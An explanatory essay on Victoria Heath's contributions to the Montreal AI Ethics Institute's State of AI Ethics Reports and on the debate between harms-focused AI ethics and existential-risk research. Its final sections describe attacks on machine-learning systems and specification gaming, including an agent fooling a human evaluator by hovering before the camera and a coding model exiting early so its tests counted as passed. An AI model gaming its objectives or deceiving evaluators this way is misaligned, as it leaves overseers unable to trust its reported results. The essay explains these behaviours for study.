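# Victoria Heath's AI ethics reports and the debate over AI safety and existential risk

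## Who Victoria Heath is, what the reports are, and what they count as harm

Victoria Heath is a researcher and communications specialist who worked with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, in 2020 and 2021. She co-authored the institute's first four State of AI Ethics Reports, which summarise research and news on the social effects of artificial intelligence. The reports deal mostly with harms-focused AI ethics, which starts from harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and poor labour conditions. Other researchers start from the possibility that far more capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps with catastrophic results. The two camps disagree about which problems deserve attention first, and some in the harms-focused camp think that talk of speculative future dangers draws attention and money away from present ones.

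### From Gulf politics to AI ethics

Heath came to AI from international affairs. She has a degree in political science and history from Virginia Tech and a master's in global affairs from the University of Toronto. She grew up in Saudi Arabia, and according to her GISWatch author profile, *Victoria Heath*, her research dealt mainly with technology, gender and security in the Gulf, including the Saudi campaigns for women's right to drive and the place, or absence, of gender in the United Arab Emirates' national AI strategy. She later became Communications Manager at Creative Commons, which publishes widely used open copyright licences. Her staff profile there, *Victoria Heath*, describes her post at the Montreal institute as a volunteer one.

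Heath rose quickly at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), the third report in the series, lists her as a researcher. Three months later, *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) lists her as Associate Director of Governance and Strategy. Between these reports she also co-wrote one on publication norms, the shared rules on whether, when and how to publish AI research that could be misused. Her biography in Volume 4 mentions work for Access Now, a digital rights group, and for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. She therefore had some familiarity with the dangers of autonomous machines, but she appears to have made no public statement on existential risk from AI.

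### How the institute made the reports

Abhishek Gupta, a machine-learning engineer at Microsoft, and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2018. Its staff compiled the first report, *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), largely from their weekly newsletter and kept the report's layout for later volumes. Most chapters cover one theme, such as privacy or disinformation. They summarize academic papers under the heading "Go Deep", often over several pages, and press articles much more briefly under "Go Wide". From the second volume on, outside experts also contributed, often by writing a chapter's opening remarks. For example, Kathryn Hume, then interim head of the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, Borealis AI, introduced the chapter on discrimination in Volume 3. Borealis AI also supported that volume, financially or otherwise.

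New volumes appeared roughly every quarter in Heath's time. The series is now annual and a different kind of publication. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's index page, *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), describes Volume 8, of November 2026, as 62 contributions from 91 people.

The digest format makes it hard to know whose opinion a given sentence expresses. Volume 1, from June 2020, has nine authors, including Heath, and its summaries carry no bylines. Any of the nine could have written its first piece, on whether robots should have rights, so quoting it as Heath's view would be a mistake. In Volume 3, from January 2021, the editors name the writer of every research summary and credit the article summaries to Gupta. Volume 4, from April 2021, follows the same practice. Heath is credited with two of its thirty or so research summaries and, with two colleagues, one set of opening remarks.

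The institute warns readers of Volume 4 that the summaries mix the original material with its staff's insights, so even in a signed summary, an opinion may belong to the paper's author or to the person summarising. Heath quotes often and names the speaker when she does, so readers can usually tell her sources' opinions from her own.

Heath co-authored the first four reports (June 2020, October 2020, January 2021 and April 2021) and none after that. In the fifth report, from July 2021, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) thanks her as one of ten contributors.

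### What Heath's signed work treats as harm

Her own opinions are easiest to see in *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, an article she wrote with Gupta for *MIT Technology Review* (Gupta and Heath, 2020). They object that the dozens of groups then drafting global guidelines for ethical AI drew their members overwhelmingly from Europe and North America. They argue that words like "fairness" and "privacy" mean different things in different places, so guidelines from a handful of regions may be useless elsewhere, or may lead to systems that entrench existing biases.

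Gupta and Heath report that authors in East Asia, North America or Europe accounted for 86% of the papers at AI conferences in 2018, and that Unicef's expert group on AI for children had no members from the Middle East, Africa or Asia, where many of the world's children live. Their main example of the resulting harm is Myanmar, where Facebook was slow to act on misinformation that led to human rights abuses. An assessment Facebook paid for partly blamed content rules that ignored the country's politics. The case is serious, but it concerns one company's moderation policy, and the article does not show that a more diverse advisory board would have written better rules. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Canada's Advisory Council on AI lacks diversity* records a *Toronto Star* piece in which Heath, Irene Poetranto and Petra Molnar argued for civil society's role in regulating AI in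 Canada.

The summaries extend the idea of harm in several directions, one of which is imagery. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) start by observing that people mostly portray AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both, across humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock photographs and films. A machine can acquire a race through its name, voice and dialect as well as its casing.

Cave and Dihal consider three explanations for why intelligent machines are imagined as White. The first is that designers, who are mostly White, may reproduce their surroundings, but this cannot be the full explanation because the same culture often imagines extraterrestrials as non-White. The second is that Western thought has long attributed intelligence, professionalism and power to White people, so people raised in it picture an intelligent machine as White. Finally, they suggest that White robot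 servants permit a fantasy of leisure that no longer includes people of colour, even as servants.

Heath (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI (Research Summary)*, opens by telling readers to search Google Images for "robot" and look at the results. The piece's strongest evidence that people carry racial prejudice over to machines is an experiment in which participants watched videos of an android that looked Black, White or East Asian. They commented significantly more negatively on the Black robot than on the others, and they aimed more than twice as many dehumanising comments at the Black and Asian robots as at the White one.

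Heath closes with more speculative harms, and she presents most of them as possibilities. White-coded machines could reinforce prejudice, and people may trust these machines over the people the machines disadvantage. Public debate about automation could also focus on the jobs of White professionals and overlook everyone else's.

Of Heath's signed pieces for the reports, the same summary comes closest to discussing AI takeover. Cave and Dihal mention the familiar story in which robots rise up and conquer humanity, and they ask why storytellers so often make the conquerors White and hyper-masculine. They answer that White audiences cannot imagine being surpassed by Black machines. Heath finds this argument interesting and relays it, but she doesn't discuss whether such a takeover could happen.

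Heath's *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2020) summarises a paper by Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, on how people in South Korea, China and Japan relate to robots. The following month, Heath moderated a panel that included Gal. Gal uses government policy, academic thought and popular culture as evidence to place each country on a range from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as a partner.

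South Korea views AI as a tool, and its official guidelines put humans clearly above machines. China's government and companies also lean toward this view, though some scholars there propose that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias against it. Japan comes closest to viewing AI as a partner. Its government's plan for "Society 5.0" imagines AI that anticipates people's needs. Heath's summary includes a comparison of this idea to online advertising.

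Gal draws three ethical problems from this survey. Designers give machines female personas that objectify women, as with a Japanese home assistant in the form of a holographic wife. They also build tools with the features of a desirable companion, which Gal calls the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox. And people who grow used to social robots may come to value human relationships less. Heath mostly reports Gal's views and offers little judgement of her own until the end, where her summary extends Gal's warning from three countries to everywhere. The survey is suggestive evidence at best. A television drama about a robot boyfriend shows what audiences enjoy, but predicting how a society will treat real machines from that requires a further argument.

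With Chinmayi Arun the injuries become much graver. Arun (2019), in *AI and the Global South*, asks how AI affects people in the "Global South", a term she stretches beyond poor countries to cover oppressed people anywhere, including refugees in Europe. Her cases differ in who does the exploiting:

| Case | Who is responsible, on Arun's account |
|---|---|
| Facebook's role in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar | A Northern company exporting a technology designed for its own society |
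| Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database, which has shut people out of welfare | A local elite |
| Facial recognition and other data collection on refugees in Europe | Governments and humanitarian agencies, sometimes with good intentions |
| Chinese surveillance systems sold to Ethiopia and Zimbabwe | A Southern exporter, with local political elites as users |

Arun's remedy is international human rights law, including assessments of a system's effect on rights, and public consultation, before a company brings the system to a new market. In *AI and the Global South*, Heath (2020) stresses a practical obstacle. Bias in algorithms is now common knowledge, but Southern countries have fewer resources and institutions for protecting marginalised people's rights. She argues that nobody can ensure those rights where citizens and civil society have little room to engage with government and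 industry. She is also more urgent here than in the other summaries, writing that the time to start reversing extractive technologies "was yesterday". This list of cases includes genocide, so harms-focused ethics covers more than small or medium-sized injuries. Unlike forecast catastrophes, these cases have already happened, to particular people.

Heath's other summary in Volume 4 covers a laboratory study by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues, and it fits the pattern less well. The researchers had 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, inflate a simulated balloon for money, with each pump raising both the reward and the chance that the balloon would burst. Some students played alone, some beside a silent robot, and some beside a robot that urged them on. The silent robot made no difference, but the students who were urged on pumped more, burst more balloons and earned more. Unlike the others,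 they did not become more cautious after a burst.

Heath suggests a follow-up in which participants get to know the silent robot first. She also asks whether it would be ethical to use a persuasive robot to help someone stop smoking. The danger in this study is a machine's influence over human judgement; no one in it suffers discrimination. The sample skewed young and female, and only small sums were at stake, so it is hard to say how widely the result applies.

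Heath, Shannon Egan and Muriam Fancy argue in their opening remarks to Volume 4 that digital technology looks like magic because companies hide its physical side. They mean cables and server farms, and above all the workers behind AI systems. In this account, the people harmed may never use the product.

A panel that Heath moderated on 24 March 2021 discussed the harm least directly tied to algorithms themselves. It concerned Timnit Gebru, a Black AI ethics researcher who, by the panellists' account, had been fired by Google a few months before. In the edited transcript, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook, explained* (2021), Katlyn Turner of MIT says Google told Gebru and her collaborators to retract a paper that had already passed peer review. Turner adds that a retraction signals to other scientists that the work is unsound.

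Turner had written the "playbook" of the title with Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, also of MIT, as the opening essay of Volume 3. "Misogynoir", a term Moya Bailey introduced in 2010, means the combined racism and sexism that Black women face. At Heath's request, the authors went through the playbook step by step. A Black woman makes a contribution that exposes an injustice. People say they don't believe she could have done it. They then justify and spread their doubt, for example by telling her she must be mistaken. Next they erase the contribution from the record, and finally they replace it with a more comfortable story. Wood traced the pattern back to Phillis Wheatley, the enslaved eighteenth-century poet whose contemporaries doubted that an African woman could have written her verse.

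Heath based her questions on the essay's account. She asked what the firing had revealed about AI ethics as a field, how to avoid leaving the work of justice to the people already harmed, and what allies should do when speaking up puts them at risk. Nobody on the panel argued Google's side, so the event is better evidence of the institute's outlook than of what happened inside the company. It does add a harm to the list, because if companies can silence the people who find faults in AI systems, all the other harms become harder to discover.

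### Alignment and existential risk

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, although some writers use the word more loosely for any fit between AI and human values. It is difficult because developers do not write out a modern system's aims. They train it on examples and rewards, and it can do well in training while learning something other than what they wanted. In a weak system, this is usually a nuisance. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The researchers who connect the two ideas fear that a system much more capable than people could pursue the wrong aims and resist correction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for action against the risk of extinction from AI. The Logic's *Doom Inc*, a critical account of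 the movement behind the statement, quotes an email asking one prospective signatory to help "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks".

Alignment researchers ask different questions from Heath and have different evidence to draw on. In her signed pieces, Heath asks who is hurt, who profits and who was missing when others wrote the rules. The writers she summarises mostly answer from history, law, cultural criticism and documented cases. Alignment researchers ask what a system will do once its makers can no longer easily check it. No AI has caused an extinction, so they reason from theory and look for early signs of trouble in experiments on existing models. Philosophers also contribute. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, Karina Vold gives a co-written chapter on how AI poses an existential risk as an example of her research,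 and the method she describes is philosophical argument.

The two agendas can raise different concerns about the same principle. One of Gal's South Korean examples is a code of ethics that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology issued in 2018, after protests over its involvement in autonomous weapons. One of its principles is that AI shall follow human intention, explicit and implicit, which is close to a definition of alignment. An alignment researcher would ask how to build a machine that reliably does that. According to Heath, Gal focused instead on a note attached to the principle, under which the machine should favour the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship when several people are involved. Gal worried that a machine that obeyed it perfectly could reinforce existing hierarchies and discrimination.

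## Present harms against future risks: what the reports say about the divide

The first chapter of the first State of AI Ethics Report opens with a summary of *Robot Rights? Let's Talk About Human Welfare Instead*, a paper by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk. The summary includes a version of the distraction argument, the complaint that speculative dangers draw attention away from present ones. About ninety pages later, a summary of another paper describes the split between near-term and long-term research as artificial. Neither summary refers to the other, and both are unsigned, so neither is evidence of Heath's view.

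### The argument from robot rights

Some ethicists argue that robots with as much agency as people would deserve rights, and that refusing them would repeat a wrong that societies have done to disadvantaged groups. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, the reply has four steps:

1. Today's robots are tools. A sentient robot may be possible in the distant future, and it should then have rights, but for now it is imaginary.
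2. AI systems already hurt people, for example by invading their privacy and discriminating against the disadvantaged.
3. Discussing the rights of imaginary robots takes focus, and perhaps resources, away from those people.
4. AI ethics should therefore concentrate on human welfare.

Most of the summary supports the first two steps. People grow fond of care robots, but they also grow fond of espresso machines, and that fondness doesn't give a machine rights. Systems that look autonomous depend on much human work, some of it tedious and badly paid, such as labelling images for other machines to learn from. According to the summary, Sophia, a humanoid robot with a rudimentary chatbot inside, is less of a threat than the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which somebody could use to spy on people's homes. In one case, a robot came into direct conflict with human welfare by blocking a pavement that a wheelchair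 user needed.

The third step has much less support. The summary gives no example of a grant, law or research post that went to robot rights instead of biased software, and the word "perhaps" seems to reflect this lack of evidence. The step also relies on the unstated assumption that people who gave up on robot rights would work on discrimination or privacy next, but a philosopher of mind might just as easily turn to animal consciousness.

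The argument changes when its target is existential risk. Whether a machine could feel anything matters to Birhane and van Dijk's argument because it is about what people owe to machines. It matters much less for alignment, since a system without feelings could still pursue the wrong aim and do great damage. A critic of alignment research therefore has to replace the first step with another claim, such as that dangerous systems are too far off for anyone to prepare for them, but can keep the third step unchanged.

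### Milder versions in Volume 2

Rumman Chowdhury, then Global Lead for Responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, introduces the chapter on the future of AI ethics in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*. She recalls a slide from her talks that listed three things she doesn't talk about: the Terminator, HAL (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs saving the world. The slide was partly a joke, but her serious point was that seemingly mundane uses of AI have the most impact.

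Chowdhury is choosing a subject here, and doesn't claim that people who discuss killer machines are harming anyone. The slide dismisses promises of salvation along with stories of doom. She also objects to a different split, between ethics "pessimists" and "tech-forward" optimists, and says people in her field are optimists too. She and Danit Gal were on the panel that Heath moderated in December 2020.

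In an op-ed in the same chapter, "Virtues Not Principles", institute researcher Ryan Khurana argues that ethical guidelines fail because companies either ignore them or turn them into publicity. He argues that the field should cultivate prudence, fortitude, temperance and justice in the people who build AI. He mentions advanced AI only in passing, writing that problems of bias, privacy and employment can be socially destructive without "some mythical Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad abilities like a person's.

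Khurana's sentence would be true even if such a system arrived the following year. He takes a side only with the word "mythical", which he doesn't argue for. But he also complains that AI ethics reacts to documented problems when it should anticipate them, and that is arguably a reason to study systems nobody has built yet.

### Four dimensions in place of two camps

Volume 1's more conciliatory summary covers *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Both institutes are known for studying long-range questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two labels combine several things that can vary separately. "Near-term" may mean that an issue involves today's technology, that its effects come soon, or that people understand it well. "Long-term" may mean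 the reverse of any of these, or that the stakes are enormous.

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a 2016 dispute to show how the labels mislead. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and so did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, and that the argument about dates obscured this.

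Prunkl and Whittlestone instead propose four dimensions, all of them matters of degree. Capabilities (how advanced the AI is) and impacts (how far ahead its effects lie) both concern time. Certainty (how well people understand a problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be) concern people's reasons for choosing a problem. The table applies the four dimensions to three worries.

| Dimension | Wrongful facial-recognition match | Mass job loss | Loss of control over AI |
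|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems already in use | Anything from today's automation to AI that can do almost any job | More advanced systems, though people dispute how much more |
| Impacts | Immediate, but lasting if police come to rely on the technology | Years to decades | Possibly permanent; the starting date is disputed |
| Certainty | Documented cases | Automation does displace workers; the eventual scale is uncertain | No catastrophe so far, so the case depends on theory and experiments |
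| Extremity | Grave for each person, who may go to jail | Millions of people, and conceivably everyone who lives by working | Up to the whole of humanity |

The State of AI Ethics Reports cover both present harms and long-term risks. In Volume 4, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* article about a bad facial recognition match that led to an arrest and time in jail. Volume 1 has a long summary of a paper on automation, which starts with ordinary job losses and ends with superintelligence. If machines did all work more cheaply than people, wages could fall below what a person needs to live, and workers would be in the position of oxen after farm machinery arrived. Job loss is therefore one problem that concerns both the near-term and long-term camps.

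*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts for the years 2025 to 2030. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, meaning those that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction. They gave 12.8% for false or misleading information, a standard present-day concern. The mean severity ratings were almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, so average severity can conceal a large difference in the likelihood of catastrophe. These figures are judgements, and the first category mixes loss of control with deliberate misuse. Still, they concern harm by 2030, not in a remote future.

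A wrongful match can also have long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could become irreversible, a question neither camp would naturally take up. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics can make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk, and the two kinds of work compete less than the distraction argument implies. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

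The Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed the four dimensions as "concrete language and tools" for discussing one another's work. But calling the divide "artificial" goes a little beyond the paper, because Prunkl and Whittlestone think the disagreements are real and the labels describe them badly. They suspect much of the split comes from a tension between certainty and extremity, because the worst possible outcomes are often the least understood. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, made the case for certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others may think the worst-off people alive today should be helped first, and better vocabulary won't settle that disagreement.

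The summary also misstates one of the long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone list "race dynamics and power relations" among them, and in that literature "race dynamics" means competition to build AI first. The institute's summary changes the phrase to "race relations, and power dynamics". The change was probably accidental, but it replaced a concern about an arms race with one about racism, a much more familiar subject for the institute.

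### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas summarized their own paper on the same divide for Volume 4, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in April 2021. Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to state their underlying beliefs more openly, but Stix and Maas suggest that researchers can set those beliefs aside for some purposes.

Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons and don't try to reconcile those reasons. They recommend it when the available information cannot settle the theoretical dispute and a shared practical problem needs attention in the meantime. They note that scholars have described the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in these terms.

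Stix and Maas base their case for urgency on the history of other fields. Experts on nanotechnology, biotechnology and missile defence sometimes achieved a good deal by acting together, and sometimes lost influence because they were divided. AI policy was still taking shape in 2021, and Stix and Maas expected it to become harder to change within years. If the two camps treated policymakers' attention as zero-sum, officials might come to see them as rival interest groups and discount both, so the distraction argument could itself help to make that attention scarce.

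They list five areas for joint work:

- finding out how national and international AI policy gets made, and how to influence it;
- comparing policy tools, such as codes of ethics, audits and publication norms;
- building a scientific culture that considers the effects of publishing AI research;
- protecting public debate and informed decisions from AI systems;
- working out how to align AI with the plural values of different groups.

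Audits are perhaps the easiest example to picture. One group wants inspectors to look for discrimination and the other for dangerous abilities, but both can support a law that gives inspectors access.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements are imperfect and can be "brittle" when conditions change. In the audit example, the agreement might break once the inspectors have a fixed budget, because somebody must then decide what they test first, and that reopens the question everyone had agreed to postpone.

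### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

By 2023 the distraction argument had reached a much larger audience. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which disputes it, quotes an editorial in *Nature* urging readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), the UK House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

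In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, including Prunkl, examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, breaking it into causal claims. One is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. Another is that it leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards the future. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They suggest more simply that ChatGPT impressed people, which led to both the investment and the fear. The companies' recent public statements also show plenty of concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand.

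Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. Between February and June 2024, they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

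The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

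One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the dozens of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest study found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. There is therefore good, though imperfect, evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

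Some readers have taken the study to prove more than it does. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

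Her caution is right, because reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak imitation of years of news coverage, and the participants were not legislators or funders. They could also rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on two problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

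Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern grows when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to be drawing much public attention away from other issues.

The institutional version of the argument remains largely untested. A proper test would compare budgets, laws and hiring before and after the surge of extinction warnings in 2023, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. The article on the Global Digital Compact makes an institutional argument close to Heath's concerns about the Global South. It quotes the view that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as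 collaterals". Surveys of newspaper readers cannot test this claim because it is about where money goes.

### How far apart the researchers are

Two recent studies measured the distance between the fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to classify them as safety, ethics or a mixture. They then mapped co-authorships, excluding people with only one paper. In the resulting network, 83.1% of links joined authors in the same category. A safety researcher could be connected to an ethics researcher within five co-authorship links in 16.9% of cases, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

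Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but their figures suggest a less complete split. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but randomly shuffled labels gave 52.9%, so the figure is weak evidence that the connection is fragile. The conferences published almost equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers, 2,874 and 2,959. Nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in safety, but safety had not displaced ethics at these venues.

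In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. Their 3,555 papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences and a collection of safety research that included preprints. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning that the paper ignored the other field or did not seriously engage with it. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers did so about four times as often as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). Another 59 tried to connect problems from both fields.

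A language model did the sorting, and the researchers checked 272 of its decisions. At first, agreement was only moderate. It improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and sometimes changed their minds, so the later figure is a less independent check. The exact percentages are uncertain, but only a great many errors could overturn a majority of 95%.

When the fields do overlap, they overlap most often on value alignment, which covers whose values a system should learn and whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. Stix and Maas had listed value alignment among their joint projects in 2021.

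### The later volumes

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has continued to focus on present harms in its recent volumes. It describes Volume 7, from November 2025, as focused less on abstract principles than on what works and what fails in practice, and Volume 8 as an account of who exercised power over AI in 2026, where governance fell short and how communities pushed back.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* has contributions from a voice actor, a county council's technology chief, a former head of Canada's First Nations Technology Council, and Wan Sie Lee, who leads policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The Montreal institute is therefore willing to publish people from safety bodies, though Lee's job covers AI governance in general and implies no particular view about extinction. Heath is not one of Volume 7's editors, and the institute does not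 name her in its description of Volume 8.

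## Safety, robustness and advanced AI in the reports

The first three State of AI Ethics Reports each have a chapter of roughly ten pages on risk. "Safety" in these chapters mostly means security, and the usual danger is a person who tricks or sabotages an AI system. Accidents get less space, and systems that pursue the wrong goal get less still. Abhishek Gupta introduces the chapters in Volumes 2 and 3 and argues that AI ethics pays too little attention to security. Heath's name is not on any of the pieces, although the summaries in the first two volumes are unsigned.

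### Attacks on AI systems

In Volume 1, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes several ways to attack a machine-learning system, including these:

- Poisoning: an attacker slips malicious data into the training material to change how the system later behaves.
- Evasion: an attacker gives a finished system an input designed to fool it, such as a stop sign with strips of tape that a car's software reads as a speed sign.
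- Model extraction: an attacker collects a model's outputs and uses them to build a copy.

One of the chapter's two long summaries describes a survey of organisations with mature machine-learning teams. Most of the organisations lacked the tools or knowledge to stop such attacks. They worried most about poisoning, probably because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. The survey covered only deliberate attacks and explicitly excluded reward hacking, the problem that interests alignment researchers most.

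In Volume 2, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises two technical papers on attacks against machine learning models. In one, researchers altered a handwritten 3 so that people still saw a 3 but a classifier reliably labelled it a 7. They also disguised malicious PDF files with as few as five changes. Sometimes they did this without access to the model, by training a substitute on similar data. The other paper introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual. These inputs waste electricity, and the delay could make a self-driving car brake too late.

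A system that resists such tricks and copes with other unusual inputs is robust. Volume 1's other long summary points out that robustness isn't always good for the people a system is used on. Protesters who wear patterned clothing to defeat facial recognition are attackers in the technical sense, and a more robust system helps the police identify them. A defence that hides which photographs a model was trained on can also stop someone from proving in court that a company used theirs. Engineers should therefore consider who benefits from a more secure system and who is harmed by it.

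### Failures without an attacker

Volume 1 also summarises an article on insurance that divides attacks on AI into intentional and unintentional ones. After Tumblr banned pornography, for example, users intentionally fooled its filter with green screens and pictures of owls. An "unintentional attack" happens when a system's goals differ from what its creators meant, though "failure" would be a better word because nobody is attacking the system.

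One example in the insurance article is a cleaning robot that sticks a wet mop into an electric socket. The robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early paper in alignment research by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They wanted to know how a robot could learn to clean without ever trying the socket, while the article is about who pays for the damage. Cyber-insurance at the time covered privacy leaks and business interruptions, but mostly did not cover injuries or property damage.

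Volume 3 covers an accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts that the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside marked crossings and could not interpret the situation until 1.2 seconds before the collision. Gupta objects to putting all the blame on the safety driver, who may have had too little time to react. In Volume 2 he calls this the "token human" problem, in which a person nominally supervises a machine but has no real power to prevent its mistakes.

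The same chapter summarises Will Hunt's study of aviation, which bears on the fear that competition to build AI will make companies neglect safety. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little sign of such neglect. Airlines were using AI first for maintenance and route planning, and they avoided competing on safety because a crash at one company frightens passengers of all of them. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, several airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

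Hunt's finding may not apply to AI developers, since aviation has strict certification and a long history of sharing information about accidents. Even in aviation, the record is mixed. The summary cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes as proof that errors are expensive, but in 2020 congressional investigators also blamed competitive pressure from Airbus.

Volume 4, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, has no chapter on risk. Heath comes closest to the subject under her own name in the opening remarks she wrote with Shannon Egan and Muriam Fancy for the chapter "Outside the Boxes". They want developers to check, before releasing an algorithm, whether it works on messy data and whether people can manipulate it. They also complain that policymakers fail to foresee future harms from AI. Their example of regulation that does look ahead concerns facial recognition, and they don't mention systems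 that might escape human control.

### Specification gaming

The reports come closest to alignment research in Volume 1's summary of a DeepMind blog post on specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. A system games its specification when it satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. The summary takes up about one of the volume's roughly 120 pages.

Its main example involves two Lego blocks. The designers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent wasn't touching the block. When the red block sits on the blue one, its bottom face is one block above the table. Turning the red block upside down on the table also puts that face about one block high. Flipping the block was easier than stacking it, so the agent flipped it and collected the reward.

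The learning method had worked, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Asking a person to judge the result doesn't necessarily help. Another agent, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to fool the human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera.

Designers can't forbid all surprising solutions, because some are good. In one game of Go, the 37th move by DeepMind's AlphaGo baffled human experts but turned out to be excellent. A supervisor has to distinguish moves like this from exploits like the flipped Lego block. The Lego exploit is easy to recognize, but the distinction is much harder to make when the system is better at the task than its supervisor.

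The institute warned in 2020 that more capable agents find cleverer exploits, and called the problem urgent. The warning has held up well, as language models trained to write code have learned to pass automatic tests without solving the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to quit a program before all its tests had run, so that the task counted as solved.

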